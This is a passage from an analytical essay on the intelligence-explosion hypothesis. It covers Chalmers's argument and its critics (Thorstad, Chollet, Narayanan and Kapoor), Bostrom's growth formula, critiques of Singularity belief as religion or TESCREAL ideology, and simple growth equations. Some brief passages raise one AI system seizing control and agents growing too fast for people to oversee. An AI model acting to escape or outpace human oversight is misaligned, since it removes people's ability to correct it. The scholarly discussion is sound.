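Every line also includes the phrase "absent defeaters", which allows for obstacles such as wars and bans. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion is much more cautious than Vinge's or Kurzweil's forecasts. Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard the argument as a talk, complained on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper defines all three, but its definitions still assume a single scale of intelligence that runs from mice to machines.

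Chalmers gives two reasons to accept the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which avoids the question of whether such a machine would really think. A machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

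The argument from evolution is the weaker of the two. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence might evolve on very few planets, and that we would find ourselves on one of them however rare they were. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers gave the argument only a secondary role because of this worry.

The second premise depends on how people first make AI. Ordinary reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to extend the method to produce geniuses on demand. A more accurate simulation of a brain wouldn't be any cleverer either, but engineers can nearly always improve programs and learning algorithms. It would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were at the upper limit of intelligence, or at the limit of what they are able to build, though a sceptic could still claim either.

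### The proportionality thesis

The third premise is the hardest to defend. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Suppose the best machine that people can design is 10 per cent more intelligent than they are. By the thesis, the machine is also at least 10 per cent better at design. Since it is the best machine people can design, it can design a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, and after about 49 generations intelligence has grown a hundredfold.

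Even if each gain is 95 per cent as large as the one before, intelligence levels off at about seven times its starting point, however many generations follow.

Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. His defence of it is brief. He expects a 10 per cent gain in intelligence to lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger. As evidence, he compares Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who invents nothing comparable. Like the Singularity Institute, he also doubts that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence. This gives good reason to think intelligence can go well beyond the human level, but it doesn't show that each gain makes the next one possible.

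The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on some other scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts it to scales that match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, but "10 per cent more intelligent" has no clear meaning in ordinary usage.

Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that doesn't rely on general intelligence. If better programmers can create systems that are better still at programming, and another ability, such as scientific reasoning, rises with programming ability, then both abilities would explode. Abilities that don't rise with programming ability would be left behind. Chalmers thinks the argument is more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

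### Defeaters

Chalmers defines a defeater as something that stops people or machines from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems. The definition has to be this narrow because, if anything that prevented a Singularity counted as a defeater, the claim that a Singularity will happen unless there are defeaters would be true by definition.

Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Motivational defeaters come from what people or machines want. People might lose interest in building AI+ or forbid it, and an AI+ might see that a more intelligent successor was not in its own interests. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely obstacle. But when he discussed them at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the US government wouldn't try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power would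 then be more likely to build it first.

MIRI's proposed treaty would be a motivational defeater, so someone can accept every premise of Chalmers's argument and still believe that governments can prevent a Singularity.

### The exchange of 2012

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the paper and then 26 responses to it from philosophers, AI researchers and others. By Chalmers's rough count, four firmly expected a Singularity, eleven leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it.

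Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument counts something as a new generation only if it improves on the last by at least a fixed amount, so the improvements can't shrink below that amount. This answers McDermott's logical point but leaves open whether improvements of that size will continue. A better reply was that a limit on intelligence wouldn't limit speed or numbers. If a system could do in one second what the hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project did in five years, it would be far beyond any human, even if its separate parts were no smarter than a brilliant person.

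Selmer Bringsjord argued that humans belong to a higher computational class that ordinary computers can never reach. If he were right, machines would never achieve human-level intelligence, so there would be no intelligence explosion. Chalmers saw little reason to believe that humans belong to such a class. If the brain does rely on some natural process that ordinary computers lack, engineers might use the same process in an artificial system.

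Robin Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually get humanity to AI++ anyway. Chalmers answered that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years, which is far less than the gap between a mouse and a person. Daniel Dennett and McDermott thought there were more important things to discuss. Chalmers replied that even a 1 per cent chance of a Singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it.

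A teacher who heard the argument at Berkeley suggested a parody in which a superteacher surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Those activities include teaching teachers, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers thought the parallel deserved reflection. A teacher who is 10 per cent better than another doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the brain limits how well anyone can teach. AI designers may escape the second problem, but the parody shows that Good's wording alone can't establish an intelligence explosion.

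Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought his argument might depend on it.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's ratio of effort to resistance, from *Superintelligence*, replaces the single thesis with two quantities:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is design effort, adjusted for its quality, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. Suppose an AI does most of the design work and its optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, intelligence becomes infinite on a definite date.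 In one of Bostrom's models, it increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

The formula is close to a definition, so sceptics can accept it. The disagreement is over whether recalcitrance would stay low. Bostrom argued that it might. The most detailed reply comes from David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University.

### The burden of proof

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful concept and that machines may come close to the human level. He objects only to the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours.

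He argues that this is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence, because very fast growth seldom lasts. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at about 11 billion by 2100. Someone who predicts an explosion has to explain why rapid improvement in AI would continue through a thousandfold increase, not just show that it is happening now.

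The best reply is to defend a smaller claim. In *rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to support. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* likewise calls the most extreme scenarios "highly improbable" but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly bring dangerous new abilities. These replies concede a good deal to Thorstad by giving up the confident prediction of a rise within days or hours, on which many older warnings relied, but the danger they still describe is enough to justify preparing for it.

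### Harder ideas

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where people catch the easy fish first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't solve this, because the problems themselves have become harder.

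The computer scientist Toby Walsh made a related argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017). He pointed out that an AI could improve itself infinitely many times and never double its intelligence, if the gains shrank quickly enough. He still expected machines to surpass human intelligence within a few decades, but without a runaway process.

Diminishing returns would stop an explosion only if ideas became harder to find faster than research effort grew. Moore's law, one of Thorstad's main examples, held for decades while research productivity fell, because companies kept increasing their spending on research. Human institutions can't increase their effort without limit, but in an intelligence explosion each success would add to the effort available for the next. Thorstad doesn't claim that diminishing returns alone settle the matter. Judging whether effort would grow fast enough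 requires growth models and measurements of research productivity.

Some of the evidence for diminishing returns in AI is poor. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, reports that annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But the gains had to shrink as scores approached the maximum of 100 per cent. El Louadi also argues that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described one. But Good's argument was about machines that surpass humans at every intellectual activity, and none existed in that time.

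### Bottlenecks

One slow step can hold up a whole process. In Thorstad's example, nine-tenths of the work in a task can go faster and the rest can't. Even if that nine-tenths took no time, the whole task would be only ten times faster. Improving AI involves many steps, including mining materials and building factories, and he thinks it implausible that all of them could suddenly become thousands of times more efficient.

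This is a strong objection to an explosion that takes days, but a weaker one to an explosion that takes years. The bottleneck in Thorstad's example limits the speed of progress without stopping it, and a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of AI progress into a year.

A software intelligence explosion would also not need the mines and factories, but it would still need computing power for experiments. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), sceptics believe that research labour and computing power are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. If they are right, a million AI researchers could soon run short of computing power. The explosion could then end soon after it began, because extra research labour would add almost nothing.

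Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tested the general idea by simulating artificial agents that made discoveries by testing hypotheses. The more intelligent agents chose better hypotheses but took just as long to test each one. When tests took 100 times longer, as experiments in the physical world might, even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed about 95 times longer to finish. An agent rated 0.9 for intelligence was never more than nine times faster than one rated 0.1.

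That ceiling largely results from how Luuk set up the model. The most an agent can do is choose the best hypothesis every time. It can't invent a quicker test, which is one of the first things a clever scientist would try. Still, the simulation illustrates why drug trials would probably lag behind software, and Luuk accepts that the delay is much shorter in purely digital fields. AI research is largely digital, so his argument is stronger against a sudden revolution in nanotechnology than against rapid progress in AI.

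### Physical limits

Growth in nature also stops when resources run out or the laws of physics prevent more of it. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, that packing more of them together makes chips overheat, and that a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. Any path to better AI will eventually meet similar limits.

Chalmers had already accepted this in 2010. He wrote that physics would probably stop speed and intelligence from growing for ever, but that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the limit. Physical limits do rule out a mathematical singularity, which Ord shows would require growth to compound infinitely many times in a finite period. But they would rule out a machine as far above us in intelligence as we are above mice only if they lay close to the human level, and Thorstad gives no evidence that they do.

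### More hardware, but how much more intelligence?

The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad points out that if intelligence had risen in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which few people believe. He also cites a study by Thompson and colleagues, which found that computing power grew exponentially in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, while performance improved only linearly. If intelligence follows the same pattern, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

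But the result depends partly on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by about ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad challenged his opponents to find a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, has since grown that way. It would be rash to conclude that AI has become more intelligent in the same proportion. Chalmers faced the same problem with "10 per cent more intelligent", and neither side can settle the argument by choosing a convenient scale.

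A more useful question is whether extra computing power would produce extra research. A commenter on *rebooting the singularity* argued that it might not. He wrote that OpenAI's own figures show linear gains in accuracy requiring exponential increases in computing power, and that running two identical AIs isn't like hiring two researchers with different ideas. One of the paper's co-authors replied that extra computing power could run more AIs on different problems, even if none of them became more accurate. He imagined a company copying Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring ordinary engineers has to accept weaker and weaker candidates.

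The commenter agreed that a few copies would add about as much as a few engineers, but thought that a company full of Avas would become a "groupthink factory" where everyone had the same blind spots. This seems right for exact copies, though developers could train AIs on different material or set them to criticise one another. The loop could stall, even with plenty of computing power, if extra copies soon became useless, while the explosion would be slower and smaller if they only became somewhat less useful.

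### Turing and Moore's law

Thorstad then argues that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives enough evidence to overcome these doubts. Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person comes from a single moment at the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it can't show that returns would stay high through dozens of later generations.

In this example, Chalmers also confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. Chalmers could answer that only design ability matters, as his more general version of the argument allows. But Turing's computers couldn't design anything, so the example still wouldn't show that better designers create better designers. Thorstad's criticism is right. It doesn't refute the proportionality thesis, but it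 removes the only historical evidence Chalmers offered for it.

Bostrom's evidence has a similar weakness. He imagined that AI doubles in ability every 18 months while researchers apply constant effort, which would mean recalcitrance was falling fast. He thought this roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad replies that intelligence hasn't doubled with the number of transistors, and that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant. The history of chips therefore suggests recalcitrance rises.

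Bostrom also suggested that an AI could improve quickly by absorbing a vast library. Thorstad answers that humanity already has the Library of Congress, which has helped us only to a limited extent. No single person has read it all, so a machine that had might make connections that people miss. But companies have since trained language models on far more text than anyone could read, and none became superintelligent as a result.

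### Intelligence and its surroundings

Thorstad accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that intelligence is a property of a machine and can increase within it. The AI researcher François Chollet denied this in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is always adapted to a particular body and environment, and that a human brain in the body of an octopus might not even keep the animal alive. He thought most of what makes people capable is in their language, books and tools rather than their brains. No one person has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own. In his view, civilisation as a whole does the inventing, and a clever machine would be one more contributor.

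Several of the responses to Chalmers in 2012 had also stressed embodiment and culture. Chalmers replied that if these are essential to intelligence, engineers can build them in by giving an AI a body and placing it among other intelligent systems. Language models have already learned from much of the written culture that Chollet had in mind. Brains matter too, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home never learns algebra. Chollet makes a good argument against a lone machine becoming all-powerful just by thinking, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion among millions of AIs with access to the Internet and laboratories.

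Klainerman doubts that AI can sustain its own improvement. He asks what objective people could have given a machine that would have led it to discover calculus or genetics. He compares self-sustaining improvement to making life from simple chemicals. Biochemists can produce many of the components of a cell, but they don't know how to make them sustain one another.

If he is right that AI can't invent new concepts, and if better AI depends on them, there will be no intelligence explosion, because progress will always have to wait for people to invent them. The best reply is Chalmers's argument that natural selection favoured only survival and reproduction, yet produced minds that discovered calculus. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to do this, so the argument shows that simple objectives can lead to new concepts, but not that companies will find a quick way to get the same result.

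### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more practical argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and over a similar number of decades. This takes time because a new method has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change the way they work. Safety rules and the harm mistakes can do slow this down further in areas such as medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's intelligence from its power, because an AI can affect the world only as far as people let it act.

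Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that recursive self-improvement is impossible. They note that AI developers already rely heavily on AI, and they expect automation to increase gradually, without one decisive moment. Their argument mostly gives reasons why an explosion would be slow to affect everyone else. An AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for hospitals to change their rules, so progress inside the company could be much faster than change outside it.

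In November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan published a list of points on which they agreed with members of the AI 2027 team. They accepted that if someone built and deployed a strong form of AGI in the near future, it would not be a normal technology. Both sides also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. The two sides still disagree about how likely any of this is in the next few years.

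### An explosion of societies

James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas accept that there may be an intelligence explosion but think most people imagine the wrong kind. In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* (*Science*, March 2026), they argue that intelligence has always been social, and that earlier leaps came from language, writing and institutions, which let people think together, rather than from better individual brains. They report that AI models trained to reason do better partly by generating a kind of debate among different points of view. They expect the next leap to come from large societies of people and AI agents, which would grow more like a city than a single brain.

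This fits Chollet's view that inventions come from civilisations, but it makes that view much less reassuring, because a civilisation of AI agents could grow much faster than ours. It also suggests an answer to the problem of the identical Avas, since a society can include members who disagree. Chalmers's argument would still apply if such societies could design better societies.

If no single machine pulls ahead, however, nobody can secure the future just by giving one machine the right goals, as the Singularity Institute once hoped to do. Evans and his co-authors recommend rules and institutions under which AI agents would check one another, as people do through courts and markets. That might prevent one system from seizing control, but it would help less if the agents as a group became too fast or complicated for people to oversee.

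## The view that belief in the Singularity is religion or ideology

Many critics are more interested in why people believe in a Singularity than in the argument for one. In *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow introduced an interview with Ray Kurzweil by saying he wasn't sure whether the Singularity was a technical or a spiritual belief system. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan called it "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and repeated the novelist Ken MacLeod's joke that it is "the rapture for nerds".

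People who call the Singularity a religion may mean that the idea resembles a prophecy, that believers have no good reasons for it, or that it is an ideology that brings some people money and power. Critics often fail to separate these claims, which need different evidence. Only the second bears directly on whether anyone should believe in the Singularity, because a prediction can resemble a prophecy or make its supporters rich and still come true.

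### Singularitarianism

Some believers set out to start a movement. The futurist Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a Singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky later asked for and got ownership of the word from him. "I define the term to involve activism," Yudkowsky wrote in a passage reproduced on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers.

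In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) described a Singularitarian as someone who thinks a Singularity is possible, expects it to benefit the world and works to bring it about. He insisted that it would be a secular, non-mystical event. But in his preface he imagines the world "a few years before the end", when programmers openly discuss how to run a "Transcendence", and it is easy to see why readers thought of religion.

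Others have used the word more loosely. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* distinguishes the early activist meaning, tied to the Singularity Institute, from a broader one that covers any attitude favouring a Singularity. For Kurzweil, a Singularitarian is anyone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life. The futurist David Wood, who has the word on his business card, uses it in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* for a set of views about the possible arrival of AGI. In Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles*, he warns that the change is likely to be "profoundly bad" if people don't pay attention.

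Yudkowsky's definition of a Singularitarian excludes anyone who expects an intelligence explosion and tries to prevent it. Yudkowsky now takes this position himself, at least on AI built with present methods.

### The pattern of an apocalypse

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies at Manhattan College, made the most detailed comparison with religion. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found the same pattern in popular books about robots and AI as in early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. The ancient texts included the Book of Revelation, Paul's letters, 2 Baruch and 4 Ezra. The most important modern ones were by Kurzweil and by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who argued in 1988 that people would copy their minds into machines.

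| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A corrupt present | Evil rules the world and good people suffer | Human bodies learn slowly, forget and die |
| A coming break | God will soon defeat evil, as he has planned | Technology will soon, and inevitably, produce machines far more intelligent than people |
| New bodies | The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies | People upload their minds into machines |
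| A perfected world | God's eternal kingdom | A universe of immortal, thinking machines |

Some beliefs about the Singularity resemble specific religious beliefs. Moravec and Kurzweil both expect future minds to bring back the dead by simulating them. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem replaces it. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, see a similar sequence in the belief that technology will create a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological life.

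For his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci also interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of the online world Second Life. Many people he met at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute said they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims, though many had read Moravec. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) reports that 30 per cent of respondents to an online survey of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one of the books he calls apocalyptic. Reading such a book doesn't make someone a believer, and Geraci accepts that most robotics research doesn't depend on apocalyptic hopes.

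Geraci has better evidence that the ideas reached governments. William Bainbridge, who managed research programmes at the US National Science Foundation, was a founding member of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that wanted to make mind uploading possible. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology bill, and a congressional report in 2007 discussed the Singularity. Geraci also claims that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology. This claim is harder to accept, because politicians had ordinary economic reasons to spend the money.

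Geraci thinks the modern hopes come from the old religious ones. He supports this with a comparison to Japan, where Shinto finds sacred power in objects as well as people. Priests there sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. This suggests that religion affects how people receive robots, but it doesn't show where Moravec got his ideas, since people can want to avoid death without being influenced by Revelation.

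The pattern also fits some versions of the Singularity much better than others. In arguing for an intelligence explosion, I. J. Good neither complained about the human body nor promised a new one. The Singularity Institute's case for Friendly AI didn't depend on uploading either. In the apocalypses Geraci studied, the outcome is fixed in advance, whereas an organisation that tries to reduce existential risk has to believe that people can change it.

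In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot (2026) extends the comparison to people who expect AI to kill everyone. Thelot sets their prediction beside a list of dates on which people have expected the world to end. These failures are a good reason to ask for evidence before believing the next prediction, but such a list could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it. Most of the failed prophets also relied on scripture or visions, so their failures are weak evidence about a forecast based on experiments with AI.

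Geraci has come close to accepting this. In 2010 he was interested in the influence of these ideas "whether or not they are plausible". In a later essay, *Engineering Prophecies*, he wrote that their resemblance to religious prophecy does make them less likely to come true, since no apocalyptic vision has yet done so. But he conceded that progress in computing can at least be measured, which makes it a better guide than a dream. He also objected that extending a trend takes no account of surprises or economic limits, and doubted that a program that suggests replies to emails was a step towards a godlike machine. Language models can now do far more than answer emails, though nobody is close to uploading a human mind.

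Whether belief in the Singularity is religious depends largely on what counts as a religion. Geraci uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the process of working out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanist groups, which hope to overcome human limits through technology, easily qualify, but a group can qualify and still be right about computers. Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, holds that the Singularity isn't a religion in itself but is compatible with religious views.

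When Horgan put his criticism to Yudkowsky in the Scientific American interview, Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to predict facts about the world by psychoanalysing people. This is a fair answer, and it applies to believers too. Many people find the Singularity ridiculous or embarrassing to discuss, and others find it inspiring, but neither reaction is evidence for or against it.

### Belief without good reasons

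The claim that believers lack good reasons is a more direct challenge. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, accuse them of fideism, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism* describes as the view that faith is independent of reason, or even opposed to it. Selmer Bringsjord, who had also replied to Chalmers, and Alexander Bringsjord published the full argument in 2012 with Paul Bello. It runs:

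1. A Singularity within about a century is "weighty", because it would matter enormously, and "unseen", because nobody has observed it.
2. There are only three views of what should support a belief in something like that. Rationalists require a deductive argument, and empiricists require direct perception. Fideists think people ought to believe without evidence, or even against it.
3. The deductive arguments for a Singularity fail.
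4. What people can perceive counts against it, since any bright toddler is far better than a computer at holding a conversation.
5. People who believe in the Singularity are therefore fideists.

Bringsjord and Bringsjord conclude that belief in the Singularity might be tolerable as a religious view "of the lowest order" but has no place in science or engineering. They don't claim that the Singularity will never happen.

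For the third step, the 2012 version disputes Chalmers's premise that there will be human-level AI. It returns to Selmer Bringsjord's idea that human minds may be more powerful than any ordinary computer. Michael Anissimov, formerly of the Singularity Institute, replied that there is no good evidence for this. The objection requires only that Bringsjord's idea could be true, because it is meant to show that the premise isn't certain, but Chalmers never said it was.

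The second step is the weakest because it leaves out the evidence people normally use for predictions, such as trends and experiments that make an outcome more or less probable. A doctor who expects a flu epidemic next winter has no deductive proof of it and can't yet see it, but isn't relying on faith. Vinge made a similar point in a reply to the 2012 version. He wrote that pure rationalism is of little use outside mathematics, so people who plan for the future should consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

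Bringsjord and Bringsjord do allow for weaker forms of rationalism, which require less than proof. But a form weak enough to admit the flu forecast would also admit a case that a Singularity is fairly likely. The strength of that case would then depend on the evidence, and calling the belief "faith" would not help to assess it.

The last step is also doubtful. Commenters on the LessWrong post *[LINK] Charlie Stross* objected that someone who offers arguments isn't a fideist, even if the arguments are bad. Chalmers may have been wrong about how intelligence grows, but he thought people needed reasons to believe him.

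Computers now hold conversations that no toddler could follow, so by the standard of the fourth step, the observation about toddlers no longer counts against a Singularity. The 2012 version also proposed a test in which a machine would have to write a program from a simple function in mathematical notation. Vinge thought this looked possible with the computers of the time, and language models now do it routinely. Neither ability shows that an intelligence explosion will follow, but the prediction has proved open to evidence, unlike a pure article of faith.

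The charge fits some believers. Matthew Bailey, who was working on a similar idea, commented under the 2011 abstract that many people who "preach" the Singularity rely on faith rather than reason, while those who study it as a possible event do not. That seems right, and Altman's and Musk's untested claims that the Singularity has arrived are an example of such preaching.

### TESCREAL

Geraci said little about who benefits from these beliefs. The scholar Syed Mustafa Ali criticised him for leaving out the history and politics of race and colonialism, a criticism that Geraci and Robinson call powerful. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made that kind of history central to their critique.

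TESCREAL is their label for the ideas behind the race to build AGI. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, it stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was an optimistic form of transhumanism that began in the late 1980s, and cosmists look forward to spreading intelligence through the universe. The rationalists are the community around LessWrong. Effective altruists look for the ways of helping others that do the most good, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future.

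Gebru and Torres coined the term in 2023 and published their paper on it in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They ask why so many companies treat AGI as an obvious goal and trace the answer to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959. In the 1990s, Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the extropians' email list. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, although he expected other developments to make this irrelevant first. Gebru and Torres argue that the old prejudices are still widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that talk of safety helps companies avoid accountability.

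This history is a good reason to examine how people in these groups talk about intelligence and whose future they value, but it can't show whether machines will improve themselves. DAIR's page *The TESCREAL Bundle* links to an article about how eugenics shaped statistics, but statistical methods still work. If eugenicists were wrong to rank people on a single scale of intelligence, an argument that uses such a scale may also be wrong, but critics would have to show the mistake in the argument itself, as Thorstad does without appealing to its origins.

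The evidence about money is stronger. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit in 2010, and Thiel became one of the company's first backers. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, partly by getting many people interested in it. Yudkowsky therefore did influence the companies, but in nearly the opposite way to what he wanted.

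DAIR also links to a *Politico* article about a cryptocurrency tycoon's huge gift to the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training. The gift shows that people with these worries have a great deal of money, but some of it pays for attempts to slow AI companies down.

The main difficulty with the label is that it groups together people who share friends and ideas but disagree about what anyone should do, so a claim about some of them may be false of others. Kurzweil opposed the pause, while MIRI wants a much longer one. Hanson rejected Yudkowsky's account of an intelligence explosion, although both had been on the extropians' list. GiveWell, one of the organisations from which effective altruism grew, refused for years to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors.

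Torres thinks the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Arc magazine reports that Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at 99.5 per cent, but Torres points out that Yudkowsky and Soares still think a benevolent superintelligence might be possible one day. This is fair to the two of them, but it doesn't describe everyone who fears superhuman machines. Bill Joy, for example, wanted people to give up the dangerous research altogether.

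The science writer Adam Becker thinks the warnings help the companies anyway. Religion News Service quotes his claim that people who predict destruction "serve the same interests" as those who promise that superintelligence will solve every problem. Stories about an all-powerful machine can make a company's product sound more valuable, and Altman's remark about Yudkowsky suggests that warnings have attracted people to the work. But if governments adopted MIRI's treaty, the companies would have to stop building their most ambitious systems. Becker's claim may describe the effect of the warnings so far, but it would be wrong about MIRI's aims.

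Gebru and Torres's best argument against AGI does not depend on this history. Engineers can test a system built for a particular task because they know what it is supposed to do and where people will use it, but nobody can specify the right tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore urge researchers to build AI for defined tasks instead. MIRI, whose founder was once part of Singularitarianism, the S in TESCREAL, makes a similar distinction in its proposed treaty.

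## When self-improvement would run away and when it would not

Whether a self-improving machine would improve faster and faster depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Economists and computer scientists have modelled this with equations, the simplest of which needs only school algebra.

### One equation, three kinds of growth

Let A stand for the capability of an AI system, and suppose that better systems do better research on AI. The standard model is:

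rate of increase of A = k × A^p

The rate of increase is how much A would gain in a year if it kept growing at its present speed. The constant k scales this rate, and the growth exponent, p, determines how much a better system speeds up its own improvement. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the rate. If p is 0.5, doubling A raises the rate by only 41 per cent, and if p is 1.5, by 183 per cent.

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year. Systems with these three exponents begin by improving at the same speed, but they soon diverge:

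| | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 3.9 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 3.90 | 4 |
| p = 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 7.03 | 7.39 |
| p = 1.5 | 1.78 | 4 | 16 | 1,600 | infinite |

The first system keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. The second grows exponentially forever, doubling every 1.4 years. The third reaches infinity after exactly four years.

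The third system grows without limit within four years because each doubling is shorter than the last. Going from 2 to 4 requires twice as much improvement as going from 1 to 2, but the system now improves 2.83 times as fast, so the second doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the first. Each later doubling is shorter by the same proportion, and the times in years, 1.17 + 0.83 + 0.59 + …, add up to 4. If p is 1, the extra speed exactly offsets the extra improvement needed, so every doubling takes the same time, and if p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

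The date on which A becomes infinite is a mathematical singularity. When A starts at 1 and p is above 1, that date is 1 / (k × (p − 1)) years away. With the same k, an exponent of 1.1 puts it 20 years away and an exponent of 1.01 puts it 200 years away, so an exponent just above 1 might not lead to anything dramatic for a long time. After ten years, systems with exponents of 0.99, 1 and 1.01 would have reached about 132, 148 and 169. Only the last would eventually become infinite, but a rough measure of AI capability could easily fail to distinguish the three.

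### Solomonoff's example

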